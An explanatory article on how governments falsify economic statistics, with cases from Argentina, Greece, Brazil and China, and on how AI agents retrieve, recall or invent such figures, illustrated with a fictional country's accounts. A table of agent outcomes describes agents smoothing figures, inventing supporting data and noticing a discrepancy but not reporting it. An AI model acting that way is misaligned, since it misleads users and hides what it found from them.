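# AI agents and falsified official statistics: detecting, repeating and inventing figures

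## How official statistics are falsified and what an AI agent does with them

Official statistics are the figures that a government or its statistical office publishes about a country, such as gross domestic product (GDP), inflation and unemployment. Lenders, investors, central banks and voters use them to judge how an economy is doing. The government being judged usually also controls the offices that collect the data, and some governments have used that control to falsify figures. To falsify a statistic is to deliberately alter the published figure or the data behind it. Honest error, weak capacity at the statistical office or a debatable but defensible method can also make a statistic wrong, but these do not count as falsification.

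Economists look for falsification mostly by comparing official figures with measures that are harder for a government to change, such as electricity use or the brightness of cities at night. In *Many shades of wrong*, a study of how governments manipulate statistics, Aragão and Linsi (2022) review this work and identify three common triggers: a hard numerical target set from outside, an approaching election, and financial trouble. Most of the biases found in this literature are modest.

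People now also ask AI agents economic questions. These agents are language models that plan steps and use tools such as search, databases and code to finish a task. An agent asked for a country's growth will normally start from the official figure, and can repeat it even if it is false. The agent can also add its own errors. Kroese (2025) warns in *Instilling Trust through Statistics* that language models can produce plausible but inaccurate economic figures even when they have authoritative sources to work from.

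### GDP, prices and a fictional country

GDP is the monetary value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a quarter or a year. "Final" means that the end user buys them, so GDP counts a loaf of bread but does not count the baker's flour a second time. Callen, in *Gross Domestic Product*, describes three ways to reach the total. Statisticians can add up the value that each stage of production contributes, the spending of final users, or the incomes that production generates. The spending approach gives an identity:

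GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Imports are subtracted because C, I and G already include the foreign goods that households, firms and the government bought.

Nominal GDP values output at current prices, so it goes up when a country produces more and also when prices rise. Real GDP removes the effect of prices. To get from one to the other, statisticians divide nominal GDP by a price index called the GDP deflator, which gives:

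real growth = (1 + nominal growth) / (1 + deflator growth) − 1

It follows that a government can exaggerate real growth in two ways, by overstating nominal GDP or by understating the rise in prices.

Consider a fictional country, Marenia, whose statistical office publishes these accounts, in billions of the local currency at current prices:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption (C) | 60 | 63 |
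| Investment (I) | 25 | 27 |
| Government purchases (G) | 15 | 17 |
| Exports (X) | 20 | 21 |
| Imports (M) | 20 | 21 |
| Published GDP | 100 | 112 |
| Rise in official deflator | | 4% |
| Published real growth | | 7.7% |

The growth rate follows from the two lines above it, since 1.12 / 1.04 − 1 is 0.077, or 7.7 percent. The year 1 figures are also consistent, but the year 2 components add up to 107, while the office published a total of 112.

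### Four strategies of manipulation

Most research on false statistics examines the published numbers. Aragão and Linsi studied what officials do, using several hundred documents on Argentina, Greece and Brazil and interviews with almost a dozen people close to the events. They chose famous scandals, so their cases show how manipulation works but not how common it is. They distinguish four strategies of manipulation.

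In outright manipulation, statisticians have a roughly correct estimate and the government makes them publish a different one that no legitimate method would produce. In guesstimating, nobody knows the true number, and politicians push the statisticians towards a convenient guess. International standards also leave national offices some freedom, which Aragão and Linsi call methodology space, and a government can exploit it by steering the offices to whichever accepted method gives the best result. Finally, a government can use indirect means, where officials leave the calculation alone and change what it measures, for instance by delaying a payment until after the end of the year. With indirect means the records can be perfectly true, although Horizons' *How countries manipulate economic data*, a magazine summary of the study, lists "the manipulation of raw data" among the four strategies.

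Outright manipulation, which is what most people picture when they hear that a government cooked its books, was rare in the cases Aragão and Linsi studied, because it takes a very strong executive and is risky if it comes out. The other strategies leave less evidence. The choice of methodology in particular can change a figure greatly. Aragão and Linsi cite a calculation for Denmark in which one category of foreign investment liabilities ranged from 22 to 156 percent of GDP, depending on which accepted method the statisticians used. Whether picking the convenient end of such a range is falsification depends partly on the definition. Under a strict definition, it is falsification only when political pressure overrides the statisticians' own judgment, and readers can't tell from the published number whether that happened.

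Argentina's government tried several of these strategies in turn. By 2007, payments on 39 percent of its public debt rose with the consumer price index for Greater Buenos Aires, so a lower official inflation rate saved the government money. In May 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the Secretary of Domestic Trade, pressed staff at INDEC, the national statistical institute, to tell him which items they priced and in which shops. Aragão and Linsi presume that he wanted to pressure the shop owners, which would have been manipulation by indirect means. The staff refused, and they refused again when Moreno then demanded changes in method.

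In January 2007 Argentina's government replaced Graciela Bevacqua, the director of the consumer price index, with a loyalist. The new team switched to a type of health insurance whose price had risen less, and took hotel prices from the government's own tourism secretariat instead of surveying hotels. These changes lowered the index somewhat, but not enough, so the team dropped every price that had risen by more than 15 percent and substituted other figures, mainly prices that the commerce secretary had agreed with producers and distributors. According to Kroese, private analysts in 2007 estimated inflation at up to three times the official rate.

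Greece is probably the best-known case, but it is less clear. In 2004 auditors from Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, raised the Greek budget deficit for 2003 from 1.7 to 4.6 percent of GDP. The main problems across the years they examined were unrecorded military spending and social security accounts for which Greece had no reliable surveys. The figure for 2009 rose much more, from 2 percent to 15.4 percent in under two years. This increase is not clear evidence that the government hid a deficit, because the 2 percent was a forecast from December 2008, and in the following year the recession cut government revenue, which by some estimates explains as much as half of the revision. (Aragão and Linsi take this from an interview with George Papaconstantinou, who became finance minister in October 2009 and was not a neutral observer.) The auditors' own estimates also kept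 changing. Aragão and Linsi conclude that Greek officials were mostly guesstimating and probably knew that their forecasts were too rosy, but not by how much.

In a 2025 post on the blog Developing Economics, Joshua Greenstein recalls that Greece also used accounting manoeuvres, with help from Goldman Sachs, to report lower deficits and debt when it wanted to join the euro. These manoeuvres would fit better under indirect means.

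In Brazil, the government of Dilma Rousseff tried two ways of improving its reported finances. It asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to change how it measured Brazilian public debt, which in 2012 was 58.7 percent of GDP by the Brazilian central bank's method and 68 percent by the IMF's. The Brazilian argument had some merit, and the IMF acknowledged part of it, but its reports kept the higher figure. The treasury also delayed repaying state-owned banks that paid out unemployment benefits, family allowances and subsidies on the government's behalf. Brazil's deficit statistics record a payment only when the government makes it, and the public debt figure left out what the treasury owed the banks, so the spending appeared in neither headline number. This required no invented figures, and the more detailed accounts even showed the delayed payments. At their peak they came to less than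 0.8 percent of GDP, but they gave Rousseff's opponents the legal grounds for her impeachment in 2016.

### Why an inconsistency does not prove intent

Honest statistics often disagree, so an analyst who finds a discrepancy between two official figures has a reason to look further but has not yet found a falsification. *How BEA Numbers Come Together* (2026), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, describes how the bureau deals with such differences when it compiles US GDP. Tax returns record depreciation on a different basis from the one national accounts need. The main survey of wholesalers leaves out those who never own the goods they sell, so the bureau adds an estimate for their inventories. Data on imports from Canada give the value at the factory, which the bureau must convert to the value at the point of export.

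In principle, GDP equals gross domestic income (GDI), the sum of all incomes from production. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2021) explains that the two differ in practice because they rest on largely different source data. The bureau publishes the gap as the "statistical discrepancy".

Revisions also arouse suspicion. On November 25, 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of third-quarter US growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent at an annual rate. President Trump called the earlier number, published before the midterm elections, "fake" and a "purposeful" error. AsiaOne's *Trump calls the pre-election GDP figures 'fake' and demands an investigation* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that he offered no evidence and that the bureau revises its figures on a fixed schedule. The bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the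 change mainly to higher investment and consumer spending. Nominal growth rose from 5.6 to 6.2 percent, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the revision. The rest reflects a smaller rise in the deflator, revised from about 2.1 to 1.8 percent by the formula above. The same release put real GDI growth at 4.4 percent, a figure not yet available when the first estimate came out. These details are consistent with a first estimate based on incomplete data.

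Large changes in official statistics can also have innocent causes. Kroese reports that when Nigeria updated the base year of its national accounts after 20 years, its economy turned out to be almost 60 percent bigger than earlier estimates. In Britain, the response rate to the main labour survey fell below 15 percent in 2023, and the statistical office temporarily stopped publishing estimates based on it.

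It is not always clear whether a figure has been falsified. China's statistics bureau stopped publishing youth unemployment in 2023 after the rate reached 21.3 percent. When it resumed the series a few months later, it excluded students, and the rate was several percentage points lower. Gordon (2025), in *China's economic data is famously unreliable*, reports that the bureau cited a need to adjust the measurement. Leaving students out may be justified, but the timing was suspicious. Outside estimates do not always settle such doubts. China's official growth rate for 2024 was 5 percent. Goldman Sachs and Citigroup estimated about the same, but the research firm Rhodium Group estimated 2.8 percent.

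Establishing intent requires evidence of what people did. Argentina is a strong case because investigators documented Moreno's demands and the official who lost her post described them. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for interfering with the statistics, as Cappiello reported in *Un fallo judicial benefició a Guillermo Moreno* (2026). The conviction may not stand, because in September 2026 an appeals court told a trial court to review whether the time limit for the case had run out, according to Cappiello's *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena* (2026).

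Nothing comparable exists for Marenia. The table doesn't show whether the missing 5 billion is a typing error, a component that the office left out, a total that it revised before the components, or a change made because a minister wanted a better number.

### What an agent does with the table

Suppose a user asks an agent how fast Marenia grew in year 2. The agent first plans what to look up, which is the growth rate and perhaps the accounts behind it. It then writes a search query or a database request, and the tool sends back text or numbers, known as a tool return. If the task needs arithmetic, the agent can write a short program, run it and read the result. Finally, the language model composes an answer word by word from everything the agent has gathered, and nothing in this process forces each number to match a tool return. Calculation does not guarantee a useful check either. An agent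 that divides 1.12 by 1.04 will get the published 7.7 percent and may take this as confirmation, although it has only repeated the office's last step. It has to add up the components to find the conflict.

The agent's work can end in five ways:

| Outcome | What happens with Marenia |
|---|---|
| It flags the problem | The answer gives 7.7% as the official rate and tells the user that the components add up to 107, not 112 |
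| It repeats the figure | The answer gives 7.7% without a warning, and the agent never found the conflict |
| It smooths the figure | The answer gives a GDP of 109.5, halfway between 107 and 112, and growth of 5.3%, and does not mention the blending |
| It invents support | The answer explains the gap with a rise in inventories of 5, which appears in no tool return |
| It notices and does not tell the user | The agent's working notes record the gap, but the answer gives 7.7% without a warning |

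Smoothing and invention both give the user a number that the statistical office never published. The 109.5 comes from a calculation, though a hidden and unjustified one. The inventory figure has no source or calculation behind it, and stating such a figure as if it were data is called confabulation. This is arguably the worse failure, because the invented figure gives the user a reason to trust the 112.

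An agent that repeats a falsified figure without noticing the gap and one that notices it but doesn't report it can give identical answers. Distinguishing them requires a record of the agent's reasoning, code and tool returns, and even that may be incomplete. The distinction matters because the first agent needs a better check, while the second already ran the check and failed to report the result.

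The agent can report that Marenia's figures conflict and by how much, and it can list possible reasons. It should not write that the government falsified its GDP, because the table does not support a claim about intent.

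## Getting the figure that was actually published

An agent can find the conflict in Marenia's accounts only if it works with the numbers the statistical office published. If it starts with a total of 108 instead of 112, the gap between the total and its components shrinks from 5 to 1, and the agent may put it down to rounding. If it starts with 117, the gap doubles, and the agent may blame the office for the agent's own error. Every other test of official statistics has the same weakness, so the agent first has to get the right figure, which chatbots have often failed to do.

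### How often chatbots return the wrong figure

At the IMF, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, tried a simple request. They asked ChatGPT for the economic growth rates of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, from 2018 to 2025. The prompt told it to take them from the latest *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's regular publication of country data and forecasts. They entered this prompt 25 times. Conversable Economist, an economics blog that quotes the test, gives these results:

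| Set-up | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| Same conversation, with the *World Economic Outlook* loaded | 5 | 14% |

The percentages can't be shares of whole tables, because ten tables can only give multiples of ten percent. Presumably the scoring counted individual growth rates, of which a complete table has 56. Runs within one conversation aren't independent, since the model can copy from its earlier tables, including their errors. The difference between 34 and 17 percent may therefore be largely due to how accurate the first table happened to be. Five runs are too few to show that loading the source makes answers worse, but loading it clearly did not solve the problem.

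Conversable Economist identifies the product only as ChatGPT, without a version or a test date, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The kind of error is more informative. Tebrake and colleagues describe the wrong answers as "dangerously 'reasonable'". In an earlier IMF presentation, *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, Tebrake (2025) reports that a chatbot gave a debt figure of 117.1, when the October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. A reader without the publication would have no reason to doubt 117.1.

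Search does not reliably fix this. In June 2025 two data scientists asked a range of chatbots and search tools for Britain's quarterly GDP growth in 1973. They took the current figures of the Office for National Statistics (ONS) as the right answer. Some of the replies, from the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), were:

| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
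|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first run | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second run | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Llama without search, first run | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama without search, second run | −1.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% | −0.9% |

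Llama, Meta's model, had no web access and gave a different answer each time, so it was probably guessing. ChatGPT's reply differed from the ONS figures only in the first two quarters. The Market Research Society found a second ONS page with different numbers, apparently because the office had revised those same two quarters after 2018, so ChatGPT may well have reported a real official figure that was out of date. One of the two testers, Jaan Nellis, told Research Live that the errors came mainly from search algorithms that picked old web pages. When the testers checked again in September 2025, Google's chatbot and its search summary, which had disagreed in the summer, gave the same figures.

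### Which version of the figure

Economists call the version of a statistic available at a given date a vintage. The first published estimate is called the first print, and later vintages include more complete data and changes of method. The US growth figures of 3.4 and 4.3 percent for the third quarter of 2026 are the first two vintages of one statistic. Both are official, so the user needs the publication date to know which one an agent has given.

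The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that AI systems often lose this information on the way to the user, and that a series can keep circulating after the statistical office has replaced it. As a parallel, it cites an experiment in which researchers had ChatGPT assess 217 retracted scientific articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. More recently, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many of the answers were reliable, but that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

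An analyst who suspects falsification sometimes needs the first published figure instead of the latest vintage. A government that exaggerated growth before an election may let its statisticians correct the number two years later. The latest vintage would then look fine, and only the first published figure would show what voters were told.

### What a model remembers

An agent can retrieve a number with a tool or recall it from what the model retained of its training text. Retrieval and recall go wrong in different ways.

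At the Federal Reserve, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, studied recall on its own. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that newer ones have long since overtaken, and gave it no search or other tools. They asked it for US economic figures quarter by quarter back to the 1940s, ran each query ten times and averaged the answers. They measured the typical size of the errors with the root mean squared error:

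RMSE = √(average of (published value − recalled value)²)

A selection of their results, in percentage points, shows how much the series differ:

| Decade | Real GDP growth | Inflation | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 3.68 | 1.46 | 0.36 |
| 1970s | 3.54 | 1.19 | 0.27 |
| 1990s | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 2010s | 1.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Claude recalled unemployment in the 2010s almost exactly but missed GDP growth by about a point, mostly because unemployment moves slowly. If the rate goes from 5.0 to 5.1 to 5.2 percent over three quarters, a model that recalls only the average is never off by more than 0.1 points. Quarterly GDP growth varies much more. If it runs at 1, 4 and 1 percent, the average is 2, which misses the middle quarter by two points. US growth figures are also annual rates, which show what a quarter's growth would amount to over a full year, so an error of a quarter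 of a point in the underlying change becomes an error of about one point. Claude followed booms and recessions well but missed many of the quarterly swings, which fits this explanation.

The larger errors in early decades are harder to interpret, and Crane and colleagues caution against reading too much into them. There may be less training text about the 1950s, but the economy was also more volatile then. For most of the series, errors also roughly doubled in the year before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. The researchers told the model always to give an answer, so the study can't show how often it would otherwise have said it didn't know.

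GDP has another difficulty, which is that several vintages of the same quarter appear in the training text, often without a clear date. Crane and colleagues tested whether the model mixed them up, which they call smoothing across vintages. They asked for the fully revised figure and estimated this equation for 1980 to 2019:

recalled growth = a + b₁ × first print + b₂ × revised figure + error

If the model recalled only the revised figure, b₁, the weight on the first print, would be about zero. It was 0.34, against 0.52 for b₂, the weight on the revised figure. With the constant dropped and the two weights forced to add up to one, the revised figure got 59 percent of the weight and the first print 41 percent. Asking for the first print instead shifted the weights to 66 percent for the first print and 34 percent for the revised figure, so the model responded to the instruction but still mixed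 the two figures.

Weighting the two estimates for the third quarter of 2026 at 59 and 41 percent would give growth of 3.9 percent, a number that the Bureau of Economic Analysis never published. If an agent averages Marenia's 107 and 112 in a program, the calculation leaves a trace in its log, but the only way to catch a blend that comes from the model's memory is to compare the answer with the database.

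A model can also blend neighbouring quarters of the same vintage, which Crane and colleagues call smoothing within vintages. To test for this, they asked for first prints and told the model to use no information from after the quarter in question. They then compared two quantities:

recall error in quarter t = first print for t − recalled value for t

surprise in quarter t+1 = first print for t+1 − professional forecast made in t

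If later data didn't affect the model's recall, its error for one quarter should be unrelated to the next quarter's surprise, which is the gap between actual growth and the forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. A simple comparison found no relationship. Crane and colleagues did find one in some periods after they controlled for current and past growth and for the growth that forecasters expected. For 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, a surprise of one point in the next quarter went with a recalled value about 0.16 points higher. For 1960 to 1989, the increase was 0.27 points. For the whole period from 1960 to 2024, there was no relationship even with the controls.

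Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it is weaker than the evidence on vintages. The test also assumes that the professional forecasts used the available information well. The evidence still matters for detecting falsification. An official series that is too smooth can be a warning sign, and a model that smooths figures when recalling them could produce that sign in an honest country's data.

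Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found more exact recall in a different model, GPT-4o. It could give unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point, precise quarterly GDP growth figures and, for some dates, the exact level of the S&P 500 share index. Crane and colleagues note that these accuracy estimates are higher than their own and suggest that the model or the prompt may explain the difference.

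Lopez-Lira and colleagues also told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5 percent. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 percent for quarters after. For quarters after its real knowledge cutoff, which it could not have memorised, it was right 40 percent of the time. This is a coarse measure, since a model that recalls growth of 3.5 percent when the actual figure was 4.5 percent still gets the answer right. But the results show that the instruction to ignore later data had no visible effect.

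Newer work on smaller open models supports the same conclusion, but less precisely. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave seven models only a date and asked whether US growth had been above or below 2 percent. Most of the models recalled which years had been strong. The study left open whether they remembered individual quarters, because few years contain both strong and weak quarters.

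A model's recall is therefore a bad check on an official figure. Suppose an agent retrieves a past growth rate and then asks the model to say, without using tools, what growth probably was that year. The model has very likely seen the official number many times, so it may repeat that number even if it is false. The two figures would then agree only because they have the same origin. Telling the model to ignore the official figure and make its own estimate is unlikely to help, given what happened with GPT-4o.

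### How often models guess

When a model does not remember a fact, it can say so or guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge, which has 3,000 open questions according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's "hallucination rate" is:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all answers that were not correct, including refusals

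A rate of 50 percent means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong. If it got 60 of 100 questions right, it answered 20 of the other 40 wrongly and declined the rest.

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Older models differed just as widely, with Gemini 3 Pro at 88 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48 percent, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The lowest rate among spring 2026 models in the firm's *All evaluations* was 17 percent, for a version of Grok 4.20.

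The benchmark's questions are not specifically about official statistics, and an agent with a working database connection has less need to guess. The rates are most relevant when a query fails or returns no data. A model that usually guesses is a risky choice in those cases, since agents sometimes invent figures when data are missing.

### Retrieving and recording a figure

StatGPT, the system that gave the IMF paper its name, takes figures from the database of an official statistical agency instead of relying on the language model's recall. The model translates the user's question into a structured query, and a program sends the query to the database. According to Tebrake and colleagues, users get the exact published figure "every time".

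That promise holds only if the agent queries the right data. Tebrake's presentation lists several US measures that could answer a question about inflation, including two consumer price indices, the price index for personal consumption and the GDP deflator. *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, a Data Stewards commentary by Stefaan Verhulst and Adam Zable, notes that even a well-designed system can return the wrong series, unit or period if the data are poorly described. The agent should therefore settle the definition before it sends the query and, if the choice would change the result, ask the user which measure they mean.

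The agent should then query the database of the office that produced the figure. Copies on other sites may be out of date, and some web pages contain invented figures. *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (Journal du Net, 2026) describes a website that its author set up with 50,000 fake statistics to see how AI search engines would treat them. It reports that seven months later, some had turned up in ChatGPT's answers, a bank's research note and an academic article.

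With each figure the agent should save enough for another person to repeat the query. For Marenia's GDP, with made-up codes and dates, the record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Publisher | Statistical office of Marenia |
| Series code | NA.GDP.CUR |
| Definition and unit | GDP at current prices, billions of local currency |
| Period | Year 2 |
| Vintage | First print, 15 March of year 3 |
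| Date of retrieval | 2 April of year 3 |
| Value in the tool return | 112 |
| Origin | Retrieved |

The series code rules out a mix-up between nominal and real GDP, and the vintage lets the analyst tell a later revision from a copying error. The Philadelphia Fed archives old vintages of US data. If a country has no such archive, the analyst has to save each release when it comes out, because the statistical office may overwrite it.

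The last entry shows whether the agent retrieved a figure or recalled it from memory. A program can check this before the user sees the answer by comparing each number in the text with the saved tool outputs and the results of recorded calculations. If a number matches neither, the agent should look it up or remove it. If the agent has only a remembered figure, the answer should say so. The check is needed even with a good database, because in most systems the language model still writes the final text and can change a number while copying it.

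### A faithful figure can still be false

All of this makes an answer faithful, meaning that it gives what the office published for a given series, period and vintage. A true figure describes the economy correctly, within the usual margin of error. An agent that had queried Argentina's consumer price index in 2007, with the right code and vintage, would have retrieved the falsified inflation rate exactly as published.

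The IMF's accuracy test compares ChatGPT's answers with the *World Economic Outlook*, so a system could score 100 percent and still repeat any false figure in that publication. Better retrieval may make a false figure more convincing, because it comes with a series code and an official source.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and present its own correction as the official figure. If Marenia's components are right and its total is wrong, GDP rose to 107, and with the official deflator real growth was 1.07 / 1.04 − 1, or 2.9 percent. That may be closer to the truth than the 7.7 percent the office published, but the agent should give 7.7 percent as the published figure and 2.9 percent as its own calculation from the published components.

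## Checking whether the accounts agree with themselves

Once an agent has the published figures, it can test them against each other before it collects any outside data. National accounts contain many numbers that should match by definition or follow from one another by arithmetic, and someone who changes one of them under pressure may forget the rest. For Marenia's second year, the five usual checks give these results:

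| Check | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Components against total | 63 + 27 + 17 + 21 − 21 = 107, published 112 | Gap of 5 |
| Production against expenditure | No output figures by industry | Not possible |
| Regions against nation | No regional figures | Not possible |
| Nominal and real growth against deflator | 1.12 / 1.077 − 1 = 4.0%, published 4% | Agrees |
| Volatility against similar countries | One growth rate | Not possible |

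The agent should report the checks it couldn't run as well as the ones it could. If it could run only two of five checks and found one conflict, a user who isn't told this may think it found one conflict in five checks.

### Components against the total

The agent should do this addition at current prices. Components of real GDP often don't add up exactly, even when nobody has falsified the accounts, because many statistical offices update the price weights every year.

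Rounding can't explain Marenia's gap, because errors of up to 0.5 in each of the five components and in the total could produce a gap of 3 at most. If the component sum is right, nominal growth was 7 percent instead of 12, and real growth was 2.9 percent instead of 7.7, as calculated earlier. If the total is right and the table leaves something out, real growth was 7.7 percent. The check can't show which rate is correct.

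Some honest explanations are easy to check. The office may have revised the total before the components, in which case their release dates will differ. It may have left out the change in inventories. But a build-up of 5 would be more than 4 percent of GDP, which is a lot for one year, and the year 1 components add up without any such item. Or the office may have estimated GDP from production and left the statistical discrepancy out of the table, which should be explained in its notes on method.

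### Production against expenditure

Output figures by industry would help check Marenia's accounts. If value added across all industries came to 112, the spending table would probably be incomplete. If it came to 107, neither side of the accounts would support the published total.

Comparing the two sides of the accounts only works if the office estimates them separately. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where it does not. Chinese provinces measure their GDP from production and also estimate local consumption and investment, which together usually exceed that GDP. The local offices assign the difference to net exports (to other provinces as well as other countries), for which they have no data. The two sides therefore always agree, however inflated the investment figure is.

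### Regions against the nation

A province can hide exaggerated GDP in its trade balance, but the exaggeration can show up when an analyst adds up all the provinces, because one province's exports to another are the other's imports. Chen and colleagues compared the sum of China's provincial GDP figures with the national GDP that the National Bureau of Statistics compiles. In the mid-1990s the provincial total was 4 to 6 percent below national GDP. After 2003 it was higher than national GDP, and from 2006 the excess was about 5 percent.

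After 2003, the whole excess of the provinces' combined GDP over national GDP was in industrial output when broken down by industry, and in investment when broken down by type of spending. In 2016 the provinces' combined investment exceeded the national figure by about 13 percent of GDP, their net exports fell short by about 8 percent of GDP, and their consumption matched. Together these differences give the 5 percent excess in GDP.

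Some of this could be innocent, since two provinces may both count the output of a firm that operates in both. But local officials also had a motive to overstate output, because in the late 1990s the Communist Party began to judge them partly on economic performance. Local governments also control the budgets and promotions of the local statistical offices. The national bureau corrects for the problem, and the 5 percent is the size of its correction. The comparison can't show whether that correction was large enough.

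To answer it, Chen and colleagues used revenue from value-added tax, which industrial firms paid on their output at a standard rate of 17 percent. Local governments had to pass much of this revenue on to the central government, so exaggerating it would cost them money. From 2009 to 2016 the revenue grew by about 5.3 percent a year, 3.4 points less than official industrial output. The researchers assumed that true output had grown in line with the tax:

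adjusted industrial output = last year's adjusted output × (1 + growth of tax revenue)

adjusted GDP = official GDP − (official industrial output − adjusted industrial output)

Industry was about a third of the economy, so a gap of 3.4 points there takes roughly 1.1 points off GDP growth. They then corrected wholesale and retail trade in the same way. Lower GDP with unchanged consumption and net exports also implies lower investment, and therefore less construction, which they corrected last. As a second method, they estimated how provincial industrial output had moved with electricity use, rail freight, trade and other indicators before 2008 and used that relationship to predict later years. Average growth of nominal GDP from 2010 to 2016 was:

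| Estimate | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Official | 11.50% |
| Industry corrected with tax data | 10.37% |
| Trade sector also corrected | 9.96% |
| Construction also corrected | 9.65% |
| Prediction from indicators, without tax or night lights | 10.88% |

The study's main result, that China overstated growth by about 1.8 points a year, comes from the fourth line. The figure for real growth is about 2 points, but Chen and colleagues used the official deflators without testing them.

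David Dollar, in a comment published with the study, found the smaller correction easier to defend. The two methods differ mainly for 2010 and 2011, when the tax method gives an overstatement of 3.3 points a year and the indicators suggest that official growth was 0.4 points too low. China had changed its tax exemptions for exporters around the financial crisis, which could have reduced tax revenue without reducing output. The study uses tax data from before export rebates, but this doesn't correct for goods on which firms never paid the tax. For 2012 to 2016, the tax method gives an overstatement of 1.3 points and the indicators give 1.0. Dollar concludes that an overstatement of about 1 point is robust, and this seems the better figure to quote.

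Later confessions support the general finding but not the details. After corruption cases against their leaders, Liaoning and Inner Mongolia published GDP figures about 22 and 11 percent below those of the year before. Chen and colleagues had estimated overstatements of 9 and 15 percent for 2015, so they identified both provinces but ranked them in the wrong order. The confessions are also imperfect evidence. Wei Xiong, the other commentator, noted that new leaders could win larger transfers from Beijing by exaggerating how much their predecessors had lied. He added that some regions admitted inflating tax revenue, which the tax method assumes they would not do.

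### Nominal growth, real growth and the deflator

The next check works backwards from the two growth rates to the rise in prices that they imply:

implied deflator growth = (1 + nominal growth) / (1 + real growth) − 1

Marenia's figures pass this check because the office divided its own total by its own deflator. The formula is more useful when applied to the sum of the components. If GDP was really 107, real growth of 7.7 percent would mean that prices fell by 0.6 percent, but the office reported that they rose by 4 percent.

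The check is also useful when an office announces growth without a deflator. According to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026), China produced 107.11 trillion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, 5.7 trillion more than a year earlier, and real growth was 4.6 percent. If the increase is at current prices, nominal growth was 5.7 / 101.41, or 5.6 percent, and the implied rise in the deflator is about 1 percent. Rounding in the published figures allows a range of 0.9 to 1.1 percent. In the same report, income per person grew 5.3 percent in nominal terms and 4.4 percent in real terms, which implies that consumer prices rose by 0.9 percent. The two price increases are close, although the measures cover different goods and need not agree.

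Over several years, the formula can also expose a suspicious deflator. In the discussion of Chen and colleagues' study, the economist Eswar Prasad observed that China's nominal growth fluctuates while its real growth is smooth, and he suspected the deflators. Suppose nominal growth is 10, 6 and 9 percent and reported real growth is 6 percent every year. The deflator must then rise by 3.8, 0 and 2.8 percent, which accounts for all of the variation in nominal growth. This can happen with honest figures if prices caused the swings, but it would also happen if a government chose the real growth rate first and set the deflator to fit.

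China reported real growth of about 5 percent during ten consecutive quarters of deflation. In *China's Economy*, Rosen, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Rhodium Group write that they know of no other economy that has combined the two for years. Their argument rests on historical precedent, since the formula does not rule the combination out.

### Smooth growth and growth that just meets the target

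To check volatility, the analyst calculates the standard deviation of growth:

standard deviation = √(average of (growth − average growth)²)

Swings in a country's growth rate should be compared with those in countries of similar size and income, over the same years and using the same kind of growth rate. China's headline figure compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so it combines four quarters of changes. The US headline figure annualizes the change in a single quarter, so it would swing more even if the two economies were identical.

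China's growth looks suspicious on this check. *Taming Cycles* (Chang, Wang and Xiong, 2025) reports that growth slowed from 10.3 percent in 2010 to 6.1 percent in 2019 without the usual cycles, and that the gap between growth and the official target narrowed to within half a point. The paper uses the first published figures, which are the ones that matter when superiors judge officials. Later revisions can change the figures considerably, as when growth for 2007 went from 11.4 to 14.2 percent.

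Chang and colleagues accept that the evidence of manipulation is strong, but doubt that manipulation could have kept growth so smooth for so long. They argue that the state smoothed actual economic activity. When a province fell one point short of its growth target, infrastructure investment rose by about 0.4 percent of GDP. After 2010, a one-point shortfall in a city was associated with extra local government debt of 0.76 percent of GDP. Roads that a local government builds to reach a target still count towards GDP, so a smooth series can be accurate.

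This kind of check can also be uninformative. From 2002 to 2008, an extra point of provincial GDP growth went with 0.9 points of extra growth in retail sales. From 2011 to 2019 the figure was 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The drop is consistent with either invented output or real spending on unneeded roads, because neither does much for household spending.

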